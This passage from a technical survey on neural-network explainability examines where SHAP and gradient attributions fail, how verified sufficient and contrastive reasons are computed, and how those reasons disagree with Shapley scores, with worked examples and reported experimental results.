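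Bilodeau and colleagues checked the theorem against networks trained on real data. They repeatedly trained a network to high accuracy, computed SHAP and Integrated Gradients for various features, and compared the scores with the model's behavior near each input. They checked whether the output rose or fell with the feature for recourse, and whether it was flat or varied for spurious features. They highlight a wine-quality dataset for recourse and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for spurious features. They plot true positives against true negatives as the threshold on the score varies. They report that the curves lie near the diagonal that corresponds to guessing, and that the tests' accuracy is no better than guessing.

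The recourse experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. Its test applies the threshold to the raw score, without dividing by the feature's distance from the baseline. In a linear model, a feature below its baseline gets a negative score when its weight is positive. If features are above and below the baseline equally often, the sign of the raw score matches the sign of the weight only half the time. The test would then do no better than guessing even on a linear model, where the theorem doesn't apply and the scores determine the slopes exactly. The spurious-features experiment doesn't have this problem, because it tests only whether the output varies.

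A wrong sign can also come from the program that estimates the scores. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that they would know what it computed. The 17-layer network counts the pixels of each color in an image and outputs the most common color, so every colored pixel in the foreground matters equally. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation that passes credit backward through the layers, found the right pixels but gave positive scores to some and negative scores to others of similar color nearby. Exact Shapley values would give interchangeable pixels equal scores, so this error comes from the approximation.

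A separate limit applies when readers want to learn about the data rather than one model. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), when features are collinear, a complete ranking of them can't be both faithful to each model and stable across retrained models that perform about equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies to a single fixed model and doesn't require correlated features.

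### When zero scores prove that a feature is unused

One zero score proves little, since the score of $g$ is zero when $k = 2$. Practitioners more often average the absolute SHAP values over a whole dataset and drop the features with the smallest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can fail even if a feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every data point.

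A model with two features shows how the zeros can arise. Suppose the data contain only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often:

| Input | In the data? | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | yes | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | yes | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | no | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(0,1)$ | no | 2 | 0.5 |

At $(1,1)$, feature 1 raises the value by 0.5 if it comes first and lowers it by 0.5 if it comes second. These two contributions happen to cancel, and both depend on outputs for inputs that never occur. Feature 1 is redundant for the two real records here. Bhattacharjee and colleagues construct a harder case in which the data lie on a ring and the output depends on feature 1 within the ring, but the feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring.

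Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by including inputs like the last two rows. The *extended support* contains every combination of values that the features take individually. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero at every point of the extended support if and only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature anywhere in it. For values that are small but not zero, they bound the effect of removing the feature, provided that the SHAP values use the extended distribution throughout. An analyst can sample from that distribution by shuffling each column of the data independently. A similar guarantee holds for KernelSHAP, even when its estimates aren't close to the true Shapley values.

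This doesn't contradict the negative results, because the exact version requires zeros at every point of a region, not at finitely many inputs. It also shows only whether the feature matters anywhere, so a feature with a large average score may still have no effect near a particular applicant.

### A test on features inside a language model

The experiment on a language model's internal features found almost no relationship between SHAP scores and the direction of steering effects. Because of what the experiment attributed and what it changed, this result does not illustrate the impossibility theorem.

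*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to express the model's activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A *probe*, a separately trained classifier, used these features to predict whether a movie review was positive. SHAP explained the probe's output, but the steering experiment changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

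The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects across 116 features. Importance is the correlation between their absolute values, and direction is the correlation between their signed values.

| Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Weight in the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP, small neural probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |

Only 0.256, 0.410 and 0.279 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In a repeat of the experiment with ten random draws of 20 features, no result for either probe remained significant after correction across all the draws.

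For the linear probe, the SHAP scores are exact, and averaging them over the evaluation sentences gives

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar a_j - \bar b_j),$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight, $\bar a_j$ its average activation over 2,000 evaluation sentences and $\bar b_j$ its average over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same movie reviews, so the difference in parentheses is sampling noise. A feature with weight 0.5 and averages of 0.30 and 0.32 gets a score of −0.01. Another background sample with an average of 0.28 would give it +0.01. Averaging therefore removes the sign of the weight, and a direction score near zero is what the design should produce even if the probe's weights predict GPT-2's behavior well. The weights themselves reached 0.410.

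Scores for single sentences don't have this defect. Most features are inactive most of the time, so an active one usually exceeds its background average and its score has the same sign as its weight. When active features were removed one at a time in the experiment, the correlation with direction was 0.144 for single-sentence scores from the linear probe and −0.311 for averaged ones.

That is still a weak correlation, perhaps partly because the probe and GPT-2 differ. A feature can help a probe recognize a positive review without influencing which word GPT-2 predicts next. The experiment was designed to test whether the scores identify features that matter to the language model, so a low correlation can mean either that SHAP explained the probe badly or that the probe is a poor stand-in for GPT-2. For the linear probe, the first explanation is ruled out.

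A further test used edited sentences, so that the cause of the change in activations was known. Adding a short clause with a sentiment word changed the activations of certain features, and SHAP scores separated those features from randomly chosen ones fairly well (0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When the edit deleted a sentiment word instead, the result was close to chance, at 0.520.

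### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem limits what a reader can infer from the attribution alone. Someone who can run the model can also change the feature and see how the output changes, and someone who can read the model's internals can learn even more.

A nonzero gradient gives the correct answer to the recourse question for small enough changes, as Bilodeau and colleagues note. At the input 1, the gradient is 1 for $f$ and −1 for $g$, so it distinguishes the two models. The gradient alone doesn't determine how small the change must be, but if the slope is $s$ at the input and can change by at most $\beta$ per unit, the slope keeps its sign for any change to the input smaller than $|s|/\beta$. Günther and colleagues similarly show that gradients are uninformative for functions whose slope is bounded but can change arbitrarily fast, and informative once the slope's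 rate of change is also bounded.

ReLU networks have no such $\beta$, because their slope jumps at creases. But changing one feature moves the input along a straight line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur's algorithm uses the weights to find every crease on that line. The output is linear between creases, so the analyst learns exactly where it rises and falls. For $g$, the only crease is at 0.5, which proves that the output falls all the way from 0.5 to 1.5. If the other features may vary too, the inputs cover a whole region, which the analyst can try to analyze with a verifier.

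Queries can also settle the spurious-features question with high probability. Bilodeau and colleagues analyze a test that evaluates the model at several values of the feature near the input. If the test reports a dependence only when it finds a different output, it has no false positives. Its chance of missing a real dependence can be bounded using a limit $L$ on how much the output can change per unit of the feature. If the output differs from $f(x)$ by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within $\delta$ of the feature's actual value, it must differ from $f(x)$ along a stretch at least $\varepsilon/L$ long. A random query in this neighborhood therefore detects the difference with probability at least $\varepsilon/(2L\delta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, this probability is at least 10% per query, and 44 queries find the dependence with probability at least 99%.

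The guarantee holds only if $L$ is at least the model's true maximum slope. Querying the model can reveal that a proposed $L$ is too low but can't confirm that it's high enough. For a ReLU network, a valid $L$ can be computed from the weights, for instance by multiplying together the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. Such bounds are often far above the true maximum slope, and the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to the bound.

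## Sufficiency, or features that guarantee the prediction

Instead of scores, an explanation can consist of a set of features and a guarantee that the prediction stays the same as long as those features keep their values. A rejected loan applicant might learn that their income and existing debt were enough for a rejection, regardless of the other entries in the application. This is a claim about the model's behavior, so a verifier can prove or refute it.

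### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

The guarantee concerns a decision, such as "approve" or "reject", and not the number behind it. Let $h(x)$ be the class that the model predicts for the input $x$, and let $R$ be a region of inputs that contains $x$. A set of features $S$ is a *sufficient reason* for the prediction if

$$h(z) = h(x) \quad \text{for every } z \in R \text{ with } z_S = x_S.$$

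The features in $S$ keep their actual values, and the rest may take any values the region allows. The set of all features is always sufficient, so the aim is to find a small sufficient set. A sufficient reason is *subset-minimal* if no proper subset of it is sufficient, and *smallest* if no sufficient reason has fewer features.

A *contrastive reason* is a set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Formally, some $z$ in $R$ agrees with $x$ on every feature outside the set and has $h(z) \neq h(x)$. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the features outside it don't form a contrastive reason, and every sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every contrastive reason. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) describes a stronger result by Ignatiev and colleagues, that the minimal reasons of either kind are the minimal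 sets that share a feature with every reason of the other kind. Researchers also call sufficient reasons *prime implicants* or *abductive explanations*.

Take a network that answers "yes" when $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is above 0, and the input $(1,1)$.

| Range of each feature | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| $[0, 1]$ | $\{1,2\}$ | $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ |
| $[0.5, 1]$ | $\{1\}$ and $\{2\}$ | $\{1,2\}$ |
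| $[0.6, 1]$ | the empty set | none |

In the first row, $x_2$ can fall to 0, which makes the expression 0 instead of positive, so $x_1$ alone is not sufficient. In the second row, $x_2$ can't fall below 0.5, so fixing $x_1$ at 1 is enough to keep the expression at 0.5 or more. In the third row, the answer is "yes" for every input in the region, so no feature has to stay fixed. The model and the input are the same in every row, so a sufficient reason depends on the region, much as a Shapley value depends on the value function.

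### The score called sufficiency

Evaluators also use "sufficiency" for a score that does not guarantee the prediction. They keep an attribution's top-ranked features, replace the others and measure how much the output changes. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* defines a version in which a set $S$ is $\varepsilon$-sufficient if the average output over the replacement values is within $\varepsilon$ of the original output, or $|v(N) - v(S)| \le \varepsilon$ in terms of a value function.

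An average can hide changes in the prediction. Suppose a model answers "yes" for positive outputs, and its output for $x$ is 1. If the output with $S$ fixed is 3 half the time and −1 half the time, the average is still 1, so $S$ gets a perfect score even though the answer changes half the time. A sufficient reason can also score badly. If the output for $x$ is 10 and drops to between 1 and 2 when the other features vary, the answer is always "yes", but the average moves by at least 8.

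Anchors and SIS, two popular methods, use sampling to look for sets of features that nearly guarantee the prediction. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, checked such sets with a verifier on three image datasets. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of handwritten digits (MNIST), 17% of traffic signs (GTSRB) and 3% of CIFAR-10 photographs. For SIS, the figures were 22%, 6% and 0%. The test is stricter than Anchors' own aim, which is only a high probability of keeping the prediction, but the results show that users shouldn't treat its output as a guarantee.

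### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard way to find a sufficient reason is a deletion algorithm:

1. Start with $S$ as the set of all features.
2. Choose a feature $i$ in $S$, and ask a verifier whether the prediction can change when only the other features in $S$ stay fixed.
3. If the prediction can't change, remove $i$ from $S$. If it can, keep $i$.
4. Repeat until every feature has had one turn.

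The set stays sufficient at every step. Testing each feature once is enough, because freeing more features only adds to the inputs the verifier must check. A counterexample that rules out freeing feature $i$ therefore still rules it out later. The final set is subset-minimal because freeing any remaining feature would make it insufficient.

It may not be the smallest, however. Consider the network

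$$f(x) = x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + x_3 - 1),$$

which answers "yes" when $f(x)$ is above 0, at the input $(1,1,1)$ with each feature free to range over $[0,1]$. If the algorithm tries feature 1 first, it can free it, because the ReLU term stays at 1. It then has to keep features 2 and 3, since lowering either one to 0 along with feature 1 brings the output to 0. The result is $\{2,3\}$. If it tries the features in the opposite order, it frees 3 and 2 and ends with $\{1\}$. Both sets are subset-minimal, but one is twice as large. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, give a similar example with three features.

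Programs usually try removing the features with the least influence on the output first, which tends to produce smaller sets but doesn't guarantee the smallest. Ranking features by SHAP score doesn't guarantee it either, because the scores can conflict with sufficiency.

Checking each feature separately and freeing every one that passes saves time but is unsound, as Boumazouza and colleagues point out. In the second row of the table above, either feature can safely be freed alone, but freeing both allows the input $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the answer is "no". Separate checks are safe for finding features to keep, because a feature belongs to every sufficient reason if changing it alone can alter the prediction.

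### How a verifier checks a set

*Interval bound propagation* is one of the simplest ways to answer the verifier's question. Each feature starts with an interval of possible values, which has zero width if the feature is fixed. The program then computes an interval for every neuron, layer by layer. The lower limit of a weighted sum uses the lower limits of inputs with positive weights and the upper limits of inputs with negative weights. The upper limit uses the opposite limits. A ReLU replaces any negative limit with zero. If the lower limit of the final output is above 0, the answer is "yes" for the whole region.

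For $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ with $x_1$ fixed at 1 and $x_2$ in $[0,1]$, the calculation is

$$[1,1] + [0,1] - 1 = [0,1].$$

The lower limit isn't above 0, so sufficiency isn't proved, and $x_2 = 0$ is a real counterexample. With $x_2$ in $[0.5,1]$, the result is $[0.5,1]$, which proves that $x_1$ alone is sufficient over that range.

These intervals are exact, but they can become too wide when a feature affects the output through several neurons. For inputs that aren't negative, a network could compute the same function as

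$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1.$$

With $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2$ in $[0.5,1]$, the first term lies in $[2,3]$ and the second in $[0.5,1]$. The interval for the output is then $[0,1.5]$, although the true range is still $[0.5,1]$. The lower limit of 0 combines the first term at $x_2 = 0.5$ with the second at $x_2 = 1$, but $x_2$ can't take both values at once. A deletion algorithm that relied on these intervals would keep feature 2 in this network and free it in the other. Sufficient reasons are implementation invariant because they depend only on the network's predictions, but the proofs a verifier finds can depend on how the network computes those predictions.

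Better verifiers reduce this error in two ways. The widely used method CROWN bounds each neuron with linear expressions in the input features instead of plain numbers. Both ReLUs in the example are always active, so the expression simplifies to $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ and the bounds are exact. *Branch and bound* divides the problem into cases. Splitting the range of $x_2$ at 0.75 lets interval propagation give lower limits of 0.25 and 0.5 for the two halves, which completes the proof.

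For models with many inputs, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, prefer to split on whether a particular ReLU is active. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so verifiers usually have a time limit and sometimes return no answer. When that happens, a deletion algorithm can keep the feature it was testing. The final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

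### The cost of the smallest reason

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, summarize what researchers have proved about the worst-case difficulty of finding these sets:

| Task | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient reason | polynomial time | one NP-hard query per feature |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-hard | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |
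| Smallest contrastive reason | polynomial time | NP-hard |

Checking whether a set of fixed features guarantees the prediction is easy for a decision tree. A program looks for a leaf with a different prediction that an input could reach without changing those features. Finding the smallest such set is harder because $n$ features give $2^n$ candidate sets. For a neural network, even checking one candidate is hard, since it involves a search over all the values of the free features. Finding the smallest set for a network therefore puts one hard search inside another, and the class $\Sigma_2^P$ covers problems of this kind. Under standard assumptions, a polynomial number of verifier queries isn't enough to solve them in the worst case.

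Some networks have a structure that avoids the outer search. A *neural additive model* feeds each feature into its own small network and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Suppose the prediction is "yes" with an output of 6, and the four features could lower the output by at most 1, 2, 2 and 4. If each feature varies independently, these losses add up. Freeing the features with losses of 1, 2 and 2 lowers the output by at most 5, so only one feature has to stay fixed. A deletion algorithm that first freed the feature with a loss of 4 could free only one more and would keep two fixed. When losses add up this way, freeing features from the smallest loss to the largest always gives a smallest sufficient reason.

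Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, turn this into an algorithm. A verifier narrows the bounds on each feature's loss until the order is certain, working on the small networks in parallel. A binary search then finds how many features must stay fixed, using a number of queries to the full model that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They compared it with a deletion algorithm that tried the least sensitive features first:

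| Dataset | Smallest reason | Time | Deletion algorithm | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 features | 36 s | 16.27 features | 637 s |
| Credit | 3.76 features | 133 s | 3.82 features | 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home-equity credit) | 5.59 features | 318 s | 9.45 features | 250 s |

The gain in size is large for two datasets and negligible for Credit. On FICO HELOC, the new algorithm is slower. Replacing each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples gave a running time of only 5 to 7 seconds, but just 31% of the resulting sets on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC were sufficient. Samples can miss a narrow dip in one of the functions $f_i$.

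An additive model can't represent interactions such as $x_1x_2$. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add terms that depend on several features at once. They prove that the problem becomes $\Sigma_2^P$-hard again, even if the number of features per term is capped. The problem remains manageable if the terms overlap sparsely, or if the explanation has to meet a stricter condition they call *strong sufficiency*.

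Strong sufficiency lets a free feature take a different value in each term. In their example, the output is $f_{12}(x_1,x_2) + f_{23}(x_2,x_3)$, and features 1 and 3 stay fixed at 1:

| $x_2$ | $f_{12}$ | $f_{23}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The sum is positive for both values of $x_2$, so $\{1,3\}$ is sufficient. It isn't strongly sufficient, because using $x_2 = 0$ in one term and $x_2 = 1$ in the other gives −4. Interval propagation made the same kind of error, but Refaeli and colleagues accept it deliberately because it lets a program analyze each term separately and add up the worst-case losses. An optimizer can then search for the smallest set. Every strongly sufficient set is also sufficient, but it may be larger than necessary. Across nine benchmarks, they found much smaller sets than the deletion algorithm did, and their models were more accurate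 than purely additive ones.

### How far the methods scale

Most networks lack this structure, and the basic deletion algorithm needs 784 queries for a single MNIST image, one for each pixel. Recent methods reduce the computation each query needs, combine queries, or extract more information from queries that fail.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation needed for queries by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network produces a range of outputs that always contains the original network's output, so any set of features that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If a check fails, the program tries the counterexample on the original network. If the original prediction changes, the feature has to stay in the set. Otherwise, the program undoes some of the merging and checks again.

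The method cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds on an MNIST classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons, where each pixel could change by up to 0.01. On a traffic-sign classifier, it cut the average from about 6.5 hours to 2.8 hours. With a limit of 100 seconds, its MNIST explanations contained 204 pixels on average, compared with 409 for the basic algorithm.

FAME, the method of Boumazouza and colleagues, frees features in batches. It computes linear bounds on the network's output, and these bounds give each feature its own worst-case loss. The losses add up, as in an additive model, so FAME can free any batch whose total loss is too small to change the predicted class. The bounds are loose if every feature can vary at once. FAME therefore computes them for regions where only a limited number of features can change, frees a batch, and then computes tighter bounds for the remaining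 features.

On a small convolutional network for traffic signs, FAME took 7 seconds to find sets that averaged 322 features. VeriX+, the leading earlier system, took 185 seconds and averaged 338. But on a fully connected network for the same data, FAME's sets were larger, averaging 333 features compared with 313 for VeriX+.

They also ran FAME on a residual network with five convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's iterative stage took about 32 minutes per image and freed an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels when each could change by 2/255. They report a lower average, 241, for the complete pipeline. In both cases, the explanation includes more than half the image.

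De Palma and colleagues tested their system, FaVeX, on networks of very different sizes. FaVeX reuses work from earlier queries and searches for counterexamples more efficiently. These are its average results for MNIST:

| Network | ReLUs | Allowed change per pixel | Pixels in explanation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 s |
| Two layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 s |
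| Convolutional, 3 layers | 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 min |
| Convolutional, 7 layers | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 min |

The last row is an average over only three images, and the two convolutional networks were specifically trained to be robust to small changes. The rows also differ in the allowed change, so they don't isolate the effect of network size.

For the two convolutional networks, De Palma and colleagues also had to change the definition of an explanation. On the largest network, the ordinary definition took about four hours per image and left 452 pixels in the explanation. The verifier had timed out on all of them, so there was no evidence that any of them mattered. The new definition still includes pixels on which the verifier times out, but lets them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. As a result, 207 of the 457 pixels in the last row have a counterexample.

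The complete set is still sufficient, but a counterexample no longer proves that a feature is necessary. In a nine-feature example, the ordinary algorithm proved that feature 8 could vary without changing the prediction. The new version found a counterexample for feature 8 because it had also let feature 7 vary after the verifier failed to reach an answer on feature 7.

In *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026) object to both the form of these explanations and the computation they require. An explanation that fixes some features and gives the others a range describes a box, which can't express a relationship between features. In the two-feature example, the condition $x_1 + x_2 > 1$ covers every "yes", while any single box covers only some of them.

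Kolárik and colleagues' method starts from a logical solver's proof that the input can't belong to another class and extracts a more general condition from that proof. To handle deeper networks, it fixes some internal neurons as active or inactive, matching their state for the input. Kolárik and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting formulas are large and complex. A more general formula isn't necessarily easier to read, since the most general one would describe every input that the network assigns to the class.

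### When exact reasons are too large

A list of 457 pixels out of 784 explains little. The list is this long partly because the definition is strict, so a single counterexample anywhere in the region, however unlikely, can force a feature into the explanation. A common remedy, used in the image experiments above, is to allow only small changes. This narrows the guarantee, because a pixel that has no effect when it changes by 0.01 might still matter if it turned from white to black.

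Another remedy is to require only that the prediction usually stays the same. A set $S$ is a *$\delta$-sufficient reason* if

$$\Pr_{z \sim D}\bigl[h(z) = h(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr] \ge \delta,$$

where $D$ is a distribution over inputs. An analyst can often estimate this probability for a given set by sampling, without reading the weights. Finding a minimal set is harder, because fixing another feature can now lower the probability.

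Suppose two independent features each take the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 with equal probability, and the model outputs "yes" unless exactly one of them equals 1. For the input $(1,1)$, the output is "yes".

| Features fixed | Probability that the answer stays "yes" |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Either one alone | 0.25 |
| None | 0.625 |

With $\delta = 0.6$, the deletion algorithm can't remove either feature alone without falling below the threshold, so it returns both. But the empty set also meets the threshold, so the result isn't subset-minimal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* cites a proof by Arenas and colleagues that finding a subset-minimal $\delta$-sufficient reason is NP-hard even for decision trees, where the exact version takes polynomial time.

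The main finding of *Unifying Formal Explanations* is that this obstacle disappears for *global* reasons, which describe the model's behavior across all inputs rather than a single prediction, as *local* reasons do. A set $S$ is globally $\delta$-sufficient if the probability above, averaged over inputs $x$ drawn from $D$, is at least $\delta$, so two random inputs that agree on $S$ should usually get the same prediction.

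The global version is monotonic, meaning that fixing more features never lowers the average. Let $p$ be the share of inputs with the same values on $S$ that get "yes". Two of these inputs chosen at random get the same prediction with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Fixing another feature divides the inputs into smaller groups, and because this expression is convex in $p$, its average over the smaller groups can't be lower than its value for the original group. In the example, the average is 0.53 with no features fixed, 0.625 with one and 1 with both.

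The deletion algorithm therefore works again, finding a subset-minimal global reason in polynomial time for decision trees with independent features. If $D$ is a fixed dataset, it does the same for any model that makes predictions in polynomial time, including neural networks. Finding a subset-minimal local reason is still NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles, even with a fixed dataset.

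Global and local reasons differ more when the goal is to find the smallest one. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm finds a global contrastive reason that is at most about log(n) times as large as the smallest one, where n is the number of records. For local reasons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP.

With a fixed dataset, the program compares predictions only on known records, so the guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs. Continuous features cause the same problem here as in conditional SHAP estimates that rely on exact matches. If every record has a different income, income alone counts as a perfect global reason. A global reason also can't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

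Exact reasons can also be too large because the region contains impossible inputs. For example, a counterexample in which a nineteen-year-old has thirty years of employment can force age into an explanation. One solution is to exclude such inputs from the region. Verifiers for ReLU networks can handle simple linear rules, such as a minimum gap between age and years of employment. The deletion algorithm still works because the guarantee remains exact.

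Excluding impossible inputs can change which features count as reasons. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in real data. If the region contains only inputs where the two match, fixing $x_2$ at 1 also fixes $x_1$ at 1, which guarantees a "yes". The set $\{2\}$ is then a smallest sufficient reason, even though the model never uses feature 2. Conditional SHAP can similarly give credit to an unused copy of a feature.

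## Where Shapley values and sufficiency disagree

Shapley values can give no credit to a feature that guarantees the output on its own. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva show this in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) with a regression tree on two features, each 0 or 1. The tree outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs $\tfrac32$ if $x_2 = 1$ and $-\tfrac12$ if $x_2 = 0$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$.

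Fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever the value of feature 2. Fixing only feature 2 doesn't, because the output could still be $\tfrac32$. So $\{1\}$ is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. Létoffé and colleagues compute SHAP scores by treating all four inputs as equally likely, so interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores.

| Coalition | Outputs averaged | Value |
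|---|---|---|
| $\varnothing$ | $-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac32,\ 1,\ 1$ | $\tfrac34$ |
| $\{1\}$ | $1,\ 1$ | $1$ |
| $\{2\}$ | $\tfrac32,\ 1$ | $\tfrac54$ |
| $\{1,2\}$ | $1$ | $1$ |

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[(1 - \tfrac34) + (1 - \tfrac54)\bigr] = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac54 - \tfrac34) + (1 - 1)\bigr] = \tfrac14.$$

Efficiency holds, since the scores add up to $1 - \tfrac34$. But feature 1 gets nothing, and feature 2 gets all the credit.

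Feature 1 scores zero only because its two contributions cancel, which depends on one leaf having the value $-\tfrac12$. If that leaf had the value 0, the scores would be $-\tfrac1{16}$ and $\tfrac3{16}$. Feature 2 would still rank first, as it does for any value of that leaf below $\tfrac12$. The gap between the scores can be arbitrarily large. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the two leaves the values $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, which makes the scores 0 and $\alpha$.

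### Relevant and irrelevant features

A feature is *relevant* to a prediction if it belongs to at least one subset-minimal sufficient reason, and *irrelevant* otherwise. Sufficient and contrastive reasons are dual, so a relevant feature also belongs to at least one minimal contrastive reason. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it. For a model with numerical outputs, these definitions depend on how close two outputs must be to count as the same, and the tree example requires them to be equal.

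A model can use a feature that is irrelevant to a particular prediction. The tree tests feature 2 whenever $x_1 = 0$, and if feature 1 changed, feature 2 would determine whether the output rose or fell. For the input $(0,1)$, where the output is $\tfrac32$, both features are relevant.

### How often the two disagree

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) enumerated all 65,536 functions that map four yes-or-no features to a yes-or-no output. For each function and each of its 16 inputs, they ranked the features by the absolute size of their exact SHAP scores and compared that ranking with the features' relevance.

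| Mismatch | Functions with at least one case | Cases per 100 function-input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 75 |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.72% | 10 |
| A relevant feature has a score of zero | 11.90% | 4 |
| One irrelevant feature is non-zero and one relevant feature is zero | 3.96% | 0.5 |

The percentages of functions are high partly because one input out of 16 is enough for a function to count. For someone explaining a single prediction, the last column is more informative.

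Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six benchmark datasets with yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 995 of the 3,200 possible inputs, and the rate ranged from 3% to 59% across datasets. No relevant feature had a score of zero. Several of these datasets are artificial logic problems, such as a six-bit multiplexer, so the rates may not hold for models trained on ordinary data.

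A construction in Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, helps explain why irrelevant features so often get nonzero Shapley values. The model outputs $x_1 \wedge x_2$ (1 only if both features are 1) when $x_3 = 0$, and $x_1$ when $x_3 = 1$. At the input $(0,0,1)$ the output is 0, and $x_1 = 0$ alone guarantees that output. But $x_3 = 1$ selects the rule that outputs 1 more often, so learning it raises the expected output, and feature 3 gets a Shapley value of 0.083 despite being irrelevant.

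The same construction works for any larger number of features, so functions with such a mismatch exist for every number of features from three up. The paper also proves a lower bound on how many functions have one, but the bound is very loose. For four features it guarantees about 250 functions, whereas the enumeration found 65,320. The evidence that mismatches are common therefore comes from small functions.

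### Continuous models

The tree's output jumps from one value to another, which might seem to cause the problem. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* rules this out with a continuous model whose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 2. With $\alpha = \tfrac14$, it is

$$f(x_1,x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ 2x_1 - 1 & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \le 1 \\ 7x_1x_2 - 6x_1 - 7x_2 + 7 & x_1 \le 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 \\ -x_1x_2 + 3x_1 + x_2 - 2 & x_1 \ge 1,\ x_2 \ge 1 \end{cases}$$

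The output is 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$, so feature 1 again guarantees the output at $(1,1)$. The average output is $\tfrac34$ over the whole square and $\tfrac54$ when only $x_2 = 1$ is known. These are the same coalition values as the tree's, so the Shapley values are again 0 for feature 1 and $\tfrac14$ for feature 2.

This model is *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning its output changes at a bounded rate. Here the slope in either feature never exceeds 8. Developers sometimes impose such a bound to make a model robust to small input changes, but the bound doesn't prevent the mismatch, because SHAP averages outputs over the whole square. Létoffé and colleagues also sketch how to smooth the creases, which extends the result to models that can be differentiated any chosen number of times.

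### Whether importance must track relevance

The critics' argument that SHAP misleads people has four premises:

- An irrelevant feature is never needed to guarantee the prediction or to change it.
- A measure of a feature's importance for a prediction should be zero for irrelevant features and only for them.
- Exact SHAP scores break this rule in both directions.
- People read SHAP scores as measures of importance for the prediction.

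The claims about irrelevant features and exact scores are mathematical facts, and few would dispute the claim about how people read the scores. The contested premise is that a feature's importance must track its relevance.

Huang and Marques-Silva defend the rule with Occam's razor. A sufficient set that contains an irrelevant feature stays sufficient without it, so there is no reason to include the feature in an explanation. They also cite Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who promised in early work on Shapley explanations that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a score of zero.

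That promise supports the rule less well than the critics suggest. It expresses the null-feature property, and feature 2 isn't null, because it raises the tree's expected output from $\tfrac34$ to $\tfrac54$. The promise also doesn't imply its converse, that a feature with a score of zero has no influence.

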